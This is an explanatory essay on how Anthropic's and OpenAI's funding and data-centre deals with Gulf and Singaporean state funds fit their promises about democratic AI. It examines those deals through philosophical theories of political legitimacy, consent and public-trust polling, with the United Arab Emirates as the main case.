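# Legitimate government and the business partners of AI developers: whether democratic promises limit who they take money from and where they build

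## The deals AI developers make with governments and the promises they have made about democracy

AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and a few others. Training and running those models takes tens of billions of dollars of outside capital and data centres that can draw as much electricity as a large city. Several developers have gone to foreign governments for money, sites or both, and some of those governments were never elected. Some of the same companies have argued in public that democracies should decide how powerful AI is introduced. Whether that argument limits whom they may do business with is partly a question about the companies and partly a question in political philosophy about what gives a government the right to rule a country, and so to spend its money and lease its land.

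Anthropic shows the contrast most plainly. In October 2024 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on the good that AI might do, that "democracies need to be able to set the terms" on which powerful AI arrives. On 14 May 2026 the company published a paper on why democracies must lead in AI. Two weeks later it announced that it had raised $65 billion from investors including MGX (Anthropic, 2026), an Abu Dhabi investment firm whose chairman is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). MGX's investment has paid off so far. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at a reported $83 each. That price valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Arab News' *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), up from $965 billion in May. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO*, counted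 the firm among the chief gainers.

In *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, Biddle (2026) contrasted the May paper with Abu Dhabi's part-ownership of Anthropic and accused the company of a double standard. Amodei had already conceded the tension in a 2025 message to staff. He wrote that taking money from the UAE and Qatar would "enrich dictators", but that it would be hard to run a business on a rule that no bad person may ever profit from Anthropic's success. WIRED obtained the message, and The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes it.

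Anthropic has not necessarily contradicted itself. A claim about which governments should set the rules for a technology is, on its face, different from a claim about who may own shares in a company that makes it. People disagree about how much the first implies about the second, and the answer may depend on the kind of deal.

### Four kinds of deal

A developer takes investment from a government when the government's fund buys its shares for cash. Several state funds invested in Anthropic's May 2026 round. GIC, which manages assets for the government of Singapore, co-led it, and the company's list of significant participants includes MGX and Temasek, a second Singaporean state investor. ActuIA's *Anthropic at $965B* counted three state vehicles there. The list omits the Qatar Investment Authority, but QIA (2026) announced on the same day that it had invested in Anthropic for the third round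 in a row. What a government can do with such a holding depends on the holding's size and the rights attached to it.

Hardware built in a host state is within reach of that state's police and courts and relies on its power grid. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* sets out a plan for a one-gigawatt cluster of chips in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI expected to switch on the first 200 megawatts in 2026. The partners are Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco, SoftBank and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company.

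When an AI developer sells to a government or its people, the buyer can use a model but gets no share in the company or possession of the machines. The UAE agreement includes this kind of arrangement too. OpenAI said the UAE would be the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide, and that OpenAI's tools would be used in government, energy, healthcare, education and transport. Under the same agreement, the UAE is to invest in the data centres that OpenAI and its partners are building in the United States under the name Stargate. Paying for those buildings and chips is different from buying shares in OpenAI, so critics of "the UAE deal" need to specify which part they object to.

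A developer can also turn customers away because of who controls them. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any company that is more than half owned by firms from regions where Anthropic does not sell, such as China, wherever that company operates. Anthropic's reason was that authoritarian states can legally compel companies under their control to share data or help intelligence services, whatever the people at those companies would prefer. It linked the change to its commitment that AI should "advance democratic interests". Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) described the change as a first for a US AI company.

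The rule is narrower than its language suggests. It depends on a list of regions that Anthropic draws up on legal, regulatory and security grounds, and a country's form of government does not by itself put it on the list. The rule also applies only to customers. The concern behind it is that a controlling owner can force a company to do what the owner wants, which would apply to one of Anthropic's own shareholders only if that shareholder had something close to control.

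### The state-backed bodies

A state-backed investor is a fund or company that a government owns or directs. The most common kind is the sovereign wealth fund, a pool of state money, often from oil revenue, that a government invests for profit.

Three of the most important bodies in these deals are from Abu Dhabi, the richest of the seven hereditary monarchies that make up the UAE. Mubadala is a sovereign wealth fund with $385 billion, and G42 is an AI company that is OpenAI's partner in the Stargate project. Together they founded MGX, which holds stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Dina (2026), in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE president's brother and security adviser. MGX now also invests money from outside Abu Dhabi. In June 2026 it had just closed a fund of nearly $50 billion with money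 from other sovereign funds in the region, large institutions, and pension funds, including some whose pensioners live elsewhere.

The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) is the sovereign wealth fund of Qatar, which is also a hereditary monarchy. Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* puts its assets at more than $580 billion and dates its first purchase of Anthropic shares to September 2025. Saudi Arabia's counterpart is the Public Investment Fund (PIF), which Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs. PIF is the parent of HUMAIN, the kingdom's AI company, whose aim Martin (2026), in *The ‘Switzerland’ of AI*, describes as a bet that Saudi Arabia can join the United States and China as an AI superpower.

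Singapore's state-backed fund GIC led Anthropic's $30 billion round of February 2026 alongside the investment firm Coatue (GIC 2026), so it has been at least as prominent a backer as any Gulf fund. Singapore holds regular elections, but the same party has won them since before independence, and observers disagree over whether the country is a democracy. Knowing that a fund is state-backed is therefore not enough to tell what kind of government is behind it.

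### What the promises commit their authors to

In his 2024 essay, Amodei proposes that a coalition of democracies secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly and deny its adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority and to offer benefits to "a wider and wider group of countries" in return for their support. Amodei calls this an entente and compares it to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered civilian nuclear technology abroad. He argues that democracies should have the upper hand, but he does not require the countries that receive the benefits to be democracies already, and he hopes that even the adversaries will eventually accept the bargain. Selling AI to a friendly monarchy could fit the plan, although it would have to support a strategy to promote democracy in return, which is an odd condition to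 set for a monarchy. The plan does not cover whether to accept capital from outside the coalition.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar case in the *Washington Post* in July 2024. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (Ma, 2024) quotes the article at length. Altman wrote that the choice was between AI advanced by "the United States and allied nations" and AI that authoritarians use to entrench themselves, and that "there is no third option". He asked for better security, far more infrastructure, new bodies to set international norms, and a "commercial diplomacy policy" that would include export controls and rules on foreign investment. He thus treated foreign money as something for governments to regulate, and he offered no rule for OpenAI in the meantime. In Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024), he also pressed Washington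 and the state governments to move faster. His two camps can overlap, because an unelected government allied with the United States could belong both with America and its allies and with those who "don't share our values".

The following May, OpenAI turned the slogan into a sales programme called OpenAI for Countries. The company helps a government build data centres at home, supplies a version of ChatGPT in the local language and contributes to a fund for start-ups. The partner country helps to pay, as Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) also reported, and invests in the wider Stargate project. OpenAI (2025) defined democratic AI as AI whose development and use protect "long-standing democratic principles", such as people's freedom to choose how they work with AI, preventing governments from using AI "to amass control", and free competition.

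All of this describes the technology and its uses. The announcement sets no test that a government must pass to become a partner, beyond OpenAI's statement that it would coordinate with the US government, and no penalty for a partner that uses AI to amass control. In a companion document on security, OpenAI seeks a broad coalition for "U.S.-built democratic AI", where "democratic" seems to refer mainly to where the system comes from. Later that month, OpenAI named the UAE as its first partner, in an announcement that referred to democratic values. The choice was consistent with the programme's own definition of "democratic", but at least surprising given the word's ordinary meaning.

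Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the firmest statement of the four: "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment." It adds that elected governments should be responsible for shaping the rules. The paper then asks policymakers to tighten controls on chips bound for China, act against Chinese companies that copy American models by harvesting their outputs, and support exports of American AI. Anthropic says it focuses on the Chinese Communist Party because no other regime is as able to use advanced AI to cement authoritarian rule. In one passage, however, it extends its concern to "any powerful authoritarian political systems with access to frontier AI systems". Abu Dhabi is authoritarian, but the paper leaves open whether it is powerful in the relevant sense and whether owning shares amounts to access. Biddle noted that the paper never mentions the emirate's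 stake.

The closest thing to advice for the companies themselves is a footnote in Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He ranks unelected governments that host large data centres as a lesser danger than China, because they could seize the machines and run the models but could not build better ones. He sees some arguments for building in those countries, but concludes that "caution is warranted" with very large sites where the rule of law is weaker. His advice does not cover shareholders.

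Taken literally, then, these texts allow a developer to take MGX's money, but the reasoning behind them applies more broadly. If democracies must lead because authoritarian rulers would use AI for their own ends, any leverage a deal gives such a ruler over a developer counts against that deal, even if the wording doesn't cover it.

### Legitimacy, authority, recognition and justice

The promises distinguish democratic governments from authoritarian ones. An authoritarian government, in the usual sense, is one whose people cannot remove it in free elections or safely oppose it. This definition describes how rulers hold power, but not whether they have a moral right to rule, which philosophers call legitimacy. Amodei uses the same idea when he writes that AI companies, despite their capabilities, lack "the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state".

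Accepted legitimacy is people's belief that their government has the right to rule. The sociologist Max Weber studied legitimacy in this sense and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), traced the belief to long tradition, faith in a particular leader, and trust in the legality of the system. A survey could in principle measure this belief, but the belief may be mistaken, and censorship can produce it. It may also vary across a population. The philosopher Tommie Shelby points out that oppressed minorities often rightly see that the order they live under is unjust. In Qatar and the UAE, where foreign workers far outnumber citizens, a measure of accepted legitimacy depends heavily on whose beliefs it includes.

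A government has de facto authority if it claims the right to rule and enough people go along with it. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz distinguished this from legitimate authority, which requires actually having that right. A junta has de facto authority as soon as it controls the ministries and collects taxes. An elected government that the junta has driven into exile may still have the right to rule, even if nobody obeys it.

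Other states grant a government legal recognition by treating it as entitled to sign treaties for its country, send ambassadors and control the country's assets abroad. Recognition usually follows effective control, though diplomacy also plays a large part. Unelected governments can be recognised, and those of the UAE, Qatar and Saudi Arabia all represent their countries at the United Nations. Control does not guarantee recognition, however, and the Taliban governed Afghanistan for almost four years from August 2021 before any state formally recognised them.

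Justice concerns whether a government's laws and the way it shares out benefits and burdens treat people as they should. The two best-known accounts of how justice relates to legitimacy disagree about whether a just government can be illegitimate. John Rawls holds that a just government is always legitimate, though a legitimate one may act unjustly. Philip Pettit agrees that a legitimate government may be unjust, but he thinks a state could also give its people a just social order and still be illegitimate, because it imposed that order in the wrong way. A Gulf ruler might cite good hospitals, safe streets and rising incomes as evidence of a right to rule, but on Pettit's account they could not establish one.

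A developer relies on different items from this list at different stages of a deal. To build a data centre, it needs a government with de facto authority that can provide land and power and keep the site safe. A contract is easier to enforce in other countries' courts if other states recognise the counterparty. Accepted legitimacy also matters if the site is to run for decades because, according to Weber, people's belief in an order makes it more stable than habit or self-interest can. Abu Dhabi can offer de facto authority and recognition, and its rulers would say it has accepted legitimacy too. A company could check all three without learning whether those rulers have the right to invest the country's wealth or commit its land.

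## Consent of the governed as the test of a legitimate government

The most familiar account of the right to rule is the consent of the governed, the idea that a government may rule people only if they have agreed to it. The American Declaration of Independence made the phrase famous, but the argument is older. John Locke used it in his *Second Treatise of Government* to defend the rule of William III, who had recently replaced James II on the English throne. Locke argued that all lawful government rests on the people's consent.

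### Locke's argument

Locke begins with people who have no government. In this "state of nature" nobody is born under anyone else's command. People may do as they like as long as they obey a moral law against harming one another's life, health, liberty or possessions, and anyone may punish those who break it. But people judge their own cases and favour themselves, and they lack a settled law, an impartial judge and enough force to carry out a fair sentence. They therefore agree with one another to form a community, and each hands over to it the private power to punish. On this account, individuals held political authority before any government existed.

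In Locke's account, everyone who joins a political community must consent to join. After that the majority decides, because Locke thought a community that needed unanimity would fall apart at once. The majority may keep the power to make laws, or give it to a few people or to one man and his heirs, so a people could consent to a hereditary monarchy.

People cannot consent to an absolute government, because nobody can hand over more power than they have. No one has a right to destroy their own life or to take other people's lives and property at will, so no one can give a ruler that right. Whatever the people agree to, their government must rule by published laws that are the same for rich and poor, and it must aim at the public good. It may not tax them without the consent of the majority or their representatives, and it may not transfer its lawmaking power to anyone else.

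An absolute monarch also fails to provide what people wanted from government in the first place, because his subjects have no judge to turn to when he wrongs them. In relation to him, they are still in the state of nature. Locke knew that such monarchs often run decent courts for disputes between subjects. He attributed this to self-interest, comparing the monarch to an owner who stops his working animals from hurting each other. By the same reasoning, the commercial courts that reassure foreign firms in Abu Dhabi are no evidence that its rulers have a right to rule.

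Locke argued that rulers hold their power on trust and lose it if they try to seize their people's property or take absolute power. The people may then set up a new government, by force if necessary. Critics said that this doctrine invited constant rebellion. Locke answered that people put up with a great deal and resist only after "a long train of abuses". He also denied that time alone makes an illegitimate government legitimate. The descendants of a conquered people may throw off the conqueror's government whenever they get the chance, until they have freely accepted it.

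### What counts as consent

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls distinguished "originating" consent, by which people found a state, from "joining" consent, by which they join one that already exists. Almost everyone alive today could give only joining consent. Locke denied that parents can give it for their children, so each person has to give it on coming of age. He thought that people fail to notice this because they consent one at a time.

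For Locke, express consent, an open declaration such as an oath, makes someone a permanent member of the state. He thinks people can also consent tacitly, through conduct. Anyone who owns land in a country, takes a room there for a week or merely travels on its roads has agreed to obey its laws for as long as they stay. This does not make them members, even if they stay all their lives. This leaves a gap in the theory, because most native citizens have never made an open declaration. Locke suggests that they join by inheriting land on the terms attached to it, but this does not explain how people who inherit no land become members.

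Immanuel Kant proposed hypothetical consent, on which a law is acceptable if everyone subject to it could have agreed to it, even if no one actually did. This version is the most promising for an unelected government, which can argue that any sensible person would accept a safe and prosperous monarchy. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. For example, a person has no right to move into a house just because the owner would have sold it to them at a fair price.

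Raz distinguished three ways in which consent might bear on legitimacy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out:

- Consent is a necessary condition, so a government without it has no right to rule. Locke and his modern followers take this view.
- Consent is not itself a condition, but only a government that enjoys its people's consent could meet the conditions that do matter. The encyclopedia puts Kant and Rawls here, because they count the consent that people would give in ideal circumstances.
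- People have a duty to consent to a government that meets the conditions, so they cannot escape its authority by refusing. David Estlund defends a view of this kind.

The encyclopedia raises the question of whether Locke's view is the only true consent theory, since on the other views something besides consent may make a government legitimate. Only on Locke's view can an actual person's refusal to consent determine whether a government is legitimate.

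### Hume's objections

In *Of the Original Contract*, David Hume agreed that consent is the "best and most sacred" foundation for a government that has it, but he denied that many do. He wrote that almost every government on record began in conquest or usurpation. Even in the revolution that Locke defended, a majority of seven hundred people decided for nearly ten million. In democratic Athens, less than a tenth of those who had to obey the laws ever voted on them, counting women, slaves and foreigners.

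Locke's reply to this kind of history was that what has happened is a poor guide to what ought to happen. Perhaps few governments have ever had the right to rule. Hume's attack on tacit consent is harder to answer. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no real choice about leaving his country. Saying that he consents by staying is like saying that a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep, and would drown if he left, consents to the captain's rule by remaining. Most people also believe they owe allegiance by birth, so they do not think of themselves as choosing anything. If staying were enough, a usurper with well-placed garrisons would have the consent of subjects who hated him.

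Hume argued that people have a duty to obey government because society could not survive without it, rather than because they have consented. He thought that adding a promise to obey explains nothing, because we would then have to ask why people should keep promises, and the answer is again that society needs them to. In judging who should rule, he gave great weight to how long a ruler or family had held power. Both arguments support the claims of the Gulf's ruling families, who keep order and have governed for generations.

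Locke concluded that absolute monarchy is not a form of civil government. Hume took this as proof that Locke's consent theory was wrong, because it contradicted what nearly everyone outside Britain believed and did. Hume's argument works only if widespread opinion is good evidence about who has a right to rule, but the subjects of an absolute monarch are rarely free to form or voice a different opinion.

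### Simmons and his critics

A. John Simmons, a contemporary American philosopher, accepts much of Hume's account of the facts but keeps Locke's test. *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, a summary of a paper he published in 1976, gives his example of a chairman who tells the board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday and asks for objections. The members say nothing, and so they consent. Simmons thinks silence counts as consent only under five conditions. People must know that their consent is in question, have a reasonable period in which to object, and know when that period ends. Objecting must also be fairly easy, and it must not bring extremely harmful consequences. If board members could object only by cutting off an arm, their silence would not be consent. Few citizens have ever been in the position of the ordinary board members, so few have tacitly consented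 to their state.

Simmons also distinguishes the act of consenting from the attitude of approval. A board member may dislike a new meeting date but consent to it because he is embarrassed to be the only one complaining. Someone may also approve of a government without ever having authorised it to do anything.

In later work Simmons distinguished justifying a state from showing that it is legitimate. A state is justified if having it is morally better than having no state. That gives people a reason to value it, but not a special duty to obey it, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his reasoning, our general moral obligations are to everyone, including the citizens of other states. The merits of Norway's institutions therefore cannot explain why a Norwegian must obey Norway's parliament in particular. Simmons thinks she has that duty only if she has actually consented.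 A state can therefore be justified without being legitimate, and Simmons thinks most or all existing states are at best justified. He still thinks a legitimate state is possible, because a state whose people had all freely agreed to it would be legitimate.

Most philosophers think arguments like these refute the idea that people consent to a government by living in its territory. In *Consent by Residence*, Puryear (2019) thinks they gave up on the idea too soon. On a visit to Barbados, he passed a sign stating that anyone who entered the port terminal consented to a search. He went in to get to the town, not to agree to a search, but he thinks he plainly consented to one. He concludes that people can consent without intending to, and even without knowing it if they should have known. In his view, educated adults understand that they come under a foreign country's authority when they enter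 it, so they can easily see that they accept their own country's authority by remaining.

Puryear responds to Hume's ship example by arguing that people can stay somewhere voluntarily even if they cannot leave. He borrows another of Locke's examples, in which a man wakes in a locked room with a friend he has been longing to see and is glad to be there. Puryear argues that people stay voluntarily if they want to be where they are, and he guesses that fewer than one in ten Americans remain only because they have no way out. He claims only that his argument works for liberal democracies, and concedes that in an oppressive dictatorship, conditioning might produce the wish to stay.

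The argument does not seem to me to reach its conclusion even for democracies.

A person can want to live in a place without consenting to its government. If staying counted as consent, a dissident who loves her country and stays to oppose its rulers would have consented to them. The sign in Barbados also works only because somebody already has the right to set terms for entering the terminal. A state would need a similar right over its whole territory before it could treat staying as acceptance, but consent was supposed to explain that right.

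Greene (2014), in *Legitimacy and democracy*, changes the required basis for consent. On what is now known as the quality-consent view, a political order is legitimate to the degree that its subjects widely consent to it because they judge that it governs well. Support that comes only from fear would not count. Legitimacy on this view is a matter of degree, whereas Simmons's test gives a yes or a no for each person.

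### Residents and citizens of the United Arab Emirates

The UAE has more than eleven million residents, and only about one in ten is a citizen. Most of the rest are foreign workers and their families. The workers chose to come, can go home and cannot vote. If residence can ever amount to consent, it should for them. Hume himself wrote that the "truest tacit consent" comes from a foreigner who settles in a country knowing its ruler and laws beforehand. Puryear's point about entering another jurisdiction also fits migrants better than people who never moved. An Indian engineer who takes a job in Dubai has compared governments and decided to live under the UAE's, which a man born and raised in Ohio may never have done.

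On Locke's account, she must obey Emirati law only while she lives there, much as a guest follows the rules of a household. She has not joined the state, and she probably never could, since the UAE grants citizenship to very few foreigners. She has therefore not transferred to its rulers any of the authority that, for Locke, makes up a right to govern. Ten million agreements like hers are good evidence that the UAE is an attractive place to work, but they do not give the ruling families a right to govern Emiratis or to invest Abu Dhabi's oil money.

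Some foreign residents have not agreed even to that. Labourers may borrow heavily to pay a recruiter and find on arrival that the recruiter lied about the wage. Others come because there is no work at home. Puryear says people who climb a tree to escape a flood do so under duress, because they want the tree only as the better of two bad options. By that standard, a labourer who would much rather be with his children may be in Dubai under duress, unlike a banker who enjoys living there. People born in the UAE to foreign parents are closer to Hume's sleeping passenger than to his settler, because they never chose to come.

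Only the citizens of the United Arab Emirates, who number roughly a million, could have consented to the state as members. The federation began with an agreement in 1971, but the rulers of the emirates made it among themselves. Political parties are illegal, and citizens elect only half the members of a national council that can advise but not legislate. In 2011 more than a hundred Emiratis petitioned for an elected parliament with full powers. Two years later a court convicted 69 people, including some of the petitioners, of plotting against the state.

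Supporters of the monarchy can appeal to an older custom in which a sheikh consults his people and depends on their loyalty. Locke offers them some support, since he accepted that early societies often put themselves under one trusted man without setting conditions. But he thought this worked only until successors with interests of their own took power, after which people could not feel safe until an assembly made the laws.

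The citizens' silence is weak evidence of consent because they can be imprisoned for years for objecting, which violates Simmons's last condition. In *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, Cíbik (2022) proposes defining tacit consent as the absence of active dissent instead of as residence. That definition could support Abu Dhabi's legitimacy only if silence counted as consent whatever its cause, but then any ruler could produce consent by arresting critics.

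Many Emiratis may still sincerely approve of a government that has made them rich and kept them safe, and on Greene's view such approval can confer legitimacy if it rests on a judgement of how well the country is run. But Song notes in *Legitimacy as Affirmation* that a regime can win its citizens' support in any number of ways. Where criticism is a crime, an outsider cannot easily tell whether that support comes from judgement, fear or habit. Even free and sincere agreement might not make a government legitimate. Rawls denied that consent can bind people to an autocratic government, a claim that van der Vossen (2021) examines in *Consent to Unjust Institutions*.

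### The same tests in the United States

The United States, with about 340 million residents, does not easily pass this test either. The conventions that ratified its constitution excluded enslaved people and women. Roughly 25 million Americans today are naturalised citizens, who gave what Locke called express consent by swearing an oath. Nearly all other Americans became citizens at birth. Nobody asked for their consent, and they could not refuse it and keep their homes. Voting does not supply the missing consent, because the law applies equally to people who abstain. Puryear would say that the great majority consent by staying, while few besides naturalised citizens meet Simmons's conditions. More than 20 million residents are not citizens and cannot vote in national elections, although many of them can eventually apply for citizenship.

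Unlike people in the UAE, Americans who reject their government can say so, organise against it and vote out the people who make the laws. These freedoms do not amount to consent on Simmons's definition, but they do mean that Americans seldom keep quiet for fear of prison.

### Comparing governments that all fail

If Simmons is right, an AI developer that dealt only with legitimate governments might be unable to deal with any, including its own. Someone who objects on grounds of consent to taking money from Abu Dhabi, but not to US government contracts, has to explain why the lack of consent is worse in Abu Dhabi.

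Locke says that a conquered people cannot have consented to their government until they are free to choose it "or at least" have secure property and standing laws to which they or their representatives have freely agreed. Americans have something close to this weaker condition. Emiratis have standing laws and, for most purposes, secure property, but no representatives who can reject a law.

Simmons meant his conditions as a test, but they can also be used to rank governments. Two of them concern how hard and how dangerous it is to refuse consent, and the UAE does much worse than the United States on both. Neither population has consented, so this ranking relies on something other than consent itself. A consent theorist can still defend the ranking. Consent matters because it gives people control over who commands them, and a government that jails people for refusing takes away more of that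 control than one that never asks for their consent.

Greene's view might produce a different ranking. The UAE could rank above the United States if most Emiratis judged their government competent and half of Americans despaired of theirs. The UAE could also rank high if a company compared states by how far they are justified in Simmons's sense, but that comparison would not consider consent.

A ranking also does not settle what an outsider should do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* distinguishes the obedience that subjects may owe a legitimate state from the duty foreigners owe it, which is usually only to not interfere. A company does not interfere with anyone by turning down a sovereign wealth fund, so it may refuse even a legitimate government's money. A consent theorist needs a further premise to show that the company must refuse an illegitimate government's money,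 for example that nobody should help rulers profit from power their people never gave them. The theorist also has to say how dangerous it must be for people to refuse consent before that premise applies, and neither Locke nor Simmons supplies a threshold.

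## Other tests of legitimacy and what they say about unelected governments

Philosophers who doubt that people consent to their governments have proposed other grounds for the right to rule. Some base it on a constitution that citizens could accept, or on citizens' share in making the laws. Others base it on how well a government serves people, or on how it can justify itself to them. A hard case for all these views is a rich hereditary monarchy that keeps its people safe, provides good services, reports high public trust and jails its critics. The United Arab Emirates comes close to this description. Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates* (2026) reports that its rulers hold all final authority, and Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; United Arab Emirates* (2026) records that in 2025 a court upheld the convictions of 53 human rights defenders and dissidents from one mass trial.

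### Reasons every citizen could accept

Rawls asked when citizens who disagree about religion and how to live may use the state to force decisions on one another, as they do when they vote. His liberal principle of legitimacy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, allows political power only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable and rational citizens could endorse. The case for those essentials must rest on political values that citizens can share, such as freedom and fairness, and not on any one religion or philosophy.

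The test requires only hypothetical agreement, so high trust in a poll does not show that a monarchy passes it. Many reasonable people would reject the claim that God or ancestry entitles one family to rule, so that claim fails. Everyone can understand an argument from order and prosperity, but it would have to justify denying citizens a vote and imprisoning those who ask for one. A reasonable citizen could refuse those terms, so the monarchy fails the test.

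Critics usually object that the test depends too much on the word "reasonable". If it covers almost everyone, hardly any constitution will pass, and if it covers only people who already hold liberal views, the definition itself rules out the monarchy. Gerald Gaus and others relax the test by letting citizens support the same arrangement for different reasons. A devout subject and a merchant could then both endorse a monarchy, but a dissident with good reasons to reject it would still count against it.

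### A share in making the laws

Rousseau thought that laws bind people only if they take an active part in justifying them, which nobody can do on their behalf. In his view, a properly run vote reveals the "general will", meaning what the common good requires. Those who lose the vote learn that they were mistaken about it, so they too follow their own will when they obey. This is hard to believe of any real election, and few modern democrats rely on it.

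Pettit's version needs no such assumption. He is concerned with domination, which means living under someone who could interfere in your life at will. A slave with a kind master is still dominated, because the master could stop being kind at any time. For Pettit, a state can impose laws without dominating its citizens only if they share equal control over it. A monarch's generosity therefore does not make him more legitimate, since his subjects cannot hold him to it. Critics reply that one voter among millions controls almost nothing in a democracy either. Pettit's defenders can answer that voters, courts and protesters together can stop a government, which Emiratis have no lawful way to do.

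Estlund doubts that equality or fairness is enough to give democracy authority, because tossing a coin is also fair. He thinks democracy has authority partly because it tends to reach better decisions than chance would. He denies that knowing better gives anyone the right to rule, so his argument doesn't support handing power to whoever decides best.

Estlund explains the duty to obey by what he calls normative consent. Suppose that after a plane crash a flight attendant orders an uninjured passenger to help the wounded. The passenger would be wrong to refuse to accept her authority, so in Estlund's view his refusal has no effect and he must do as she says. Estlund uses this to explain why democratic laws bind outvoted citizens. A monarch could try the same argument, but he would have to show that people do wrong by refusing hereditary rule even where elections are possible. Simmons's followers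 reject the whole idea because they think a refusal can count even when it is wrong. For example, even if I ought to lend my neighbour my car, she may not take it if I say no.

### Results for the people governed

Raz's theory is the most favourable to a competent monarchy. He thinks an authority gives people "pre-emptive" reasons, which replace some of the reasons they would otherwise weigh. A teacher who sets homework expects her pupils to do it because she said so. Raz thinks such orders should be based on reasons that already apply to the people who receive them. His normal justification thesis is that someone normally has authority over you if you are likely to act on those reasons better by following their directives than by using your own judgement. He calls this the service conception, because a legitimate authority serves the people it commands.

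Elections play no direct part in this test, and a government can pass it on some subjects and fail on others. Most people, in Abu Dhabi as in Ohio, are safer following the state's rules on medicines or building design than working these things out alone. Raz makes an exception where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, and what to think of one's rulers is a plausible example. The monarchy would then have legitimate authority over fire safety but none to forbid criticism. Jailing critics also weakens its claim to authority on other subjects, since officials who hear no criticism find out about their mistakes late. Amartya Sen's finding that democracies prevent famines is the best-known evidence for this.

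Scott Hershovitz objected that Raz considers only how good the orders are, not who gets to give them. In a democracy the people who make the rules are also bound by them, but this makes no difference under Raz's test. Estlund and Cristina Lafont add that being right is different from being entitled to command. Raz answered that this shows only that good judgement is not enough for authority, not that it is unnecessary.

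Allen Buchanan holds that a state is legitimate if and only if it is morally justified in wielding political power. This requires minimal justice, which means that the state does a credible job of protecting everyone's basic human rights, by means that respect those rights. He thinks a duty to obey the state requires more than legitimacy. Good policing and hospitals count in the monarchy's favour, and locking people up for peaceful dissent counts against it. Buchanan also holds that legitimacy requires democracy where democracy is achievable. A poor country just out of a civil war might be excused, but a rich and stable one could hardly claim that it cannot hold elections.

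The main complaint about Buchanan is that he conflates legitimacy with justice, which Pettit treats separately. Buchanan's democratic condition partly answers this complaint, but he still has to say how many political prisoners a state may hold before it no longer credibly protects rights.

### Justification in a country's own terms

Bernard Williams thought that philosophers too often apply private morality to politics. He thought the first political question is how to secure order, safety and the conditions for cooperation. Hobbes thought any ruler who protected his subjects was legitimate, but Williams thought a state must both protect its subjects and justify how it does so. He called the demand for this justification the basic legitimation demand. The justification has to make sense to the state's subjects in their own time and place, so Williams did not require every state in history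 to be a liberal democracy.

He added that people's acceptance of a justification does not count if the power being justified produced it. A monarchy can tell most of its subjects that it has kept them safe and followed their customs, but their agreement proves little if it controls the schools and newspapers. It has also offered the imprisoned dissident nothing but force. Jonathan Leader Maynard and Alex Worsnip question whether a special political standard of this kind exists, and discounting manufactured agreement does look like an ordinary moral principle.

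In Weber's sense, a monarchy is legitimate if its subjects sincerely believe in its right to rule, and the jailed critics matter only if they show that this belief is weak. David Beetham objected that a government is legitimate when "it can be justified in terms of" its subjects' beliefs about how rulers should govern, which may differ from their opinion of the government itself. For example, people might think well of their sheikh and also believe that a rightful sheikh consults them. If he has stopped consulting anyone, his rule fails by their own standards, even if they tell pollsters they support him. A weakness of Beetham's test is that rulers can shape those standards too.

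### What people tell pollsters

Edelman (2026), a public relations firm, surveyed 33,938 people online in 28 countries between 23 October and 18 November 2025, with at least 1,200 in each. Respondents rated how far they trusted business, government, the media and non-governmental organisations to do what is right on a nine-point scale, and Edelman counted the top four points as trust. Average trust across the four institutions was 80% in the UAE, 73% in Saudi Arabia, 64% in Singapore and 47% in the United States. Trust in government alone seems to be higher than these averages in the Gulf. Riyadh Daily reports 89% for Saudi Arabia in the same survey, and Travels Dubai's *UAE emerges as one of the world’s most trusting nations in 2025* (2025) gives 82% for the UAE a year earlier.

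People can trust a government to do what is right without believing that it has a right to rule. Prosperity may explain part of the result. Edelman found that 63% of people in the UAE expected the next generation to be better off, against 21% in the United States. The firm's chief executive, Richard Edelman (2025), wrote that trust rises with economic growth and that single-party states score higher in the survey.

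The UAE sample is also meant to reflect the country's mix of nationalities. If one in ten respondents was a citizen, about 120 citizens took part, which is too few to measure citizens' views to within ten percentage points at the confidence level Edelman uses.

Edelman left the UAE, Saudi Arabia and China out of a 2024 reanalysis of polarisation because they "lack political pluralism", according to CAAD's *An Untrustworthy Barometer* (2025), which accuses the firm of using its polling to promote its clients.

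Fear may also affect the answers, and researchers can test for this with a list experiment. They divide respondents at random into two groups. One group might see three harmless statements, while the other sees the same three plus a statement of support for the ruler. Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, not which ones. If the first group agrees with 1.2 statements on average and the second with 2.0, the difference of 0.8 implies that 80% support the ruler.

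Timothy Frye, Scott Gehlbach, Kyle Marquardt and Ora John Reuter used list experiments in Russia in early 2015. They estimated support for Vladimir Putin at about 80%, within ten points of the figure from direct questions, and concluded that his popularity was largely real. In China, by contrast, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick reported in 2024 that more than 90% of respondents backed the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50% to 70% did in list experiments. List experiments can also err, because longer lists can make people undercount and nervous respondents may distrust even this format.

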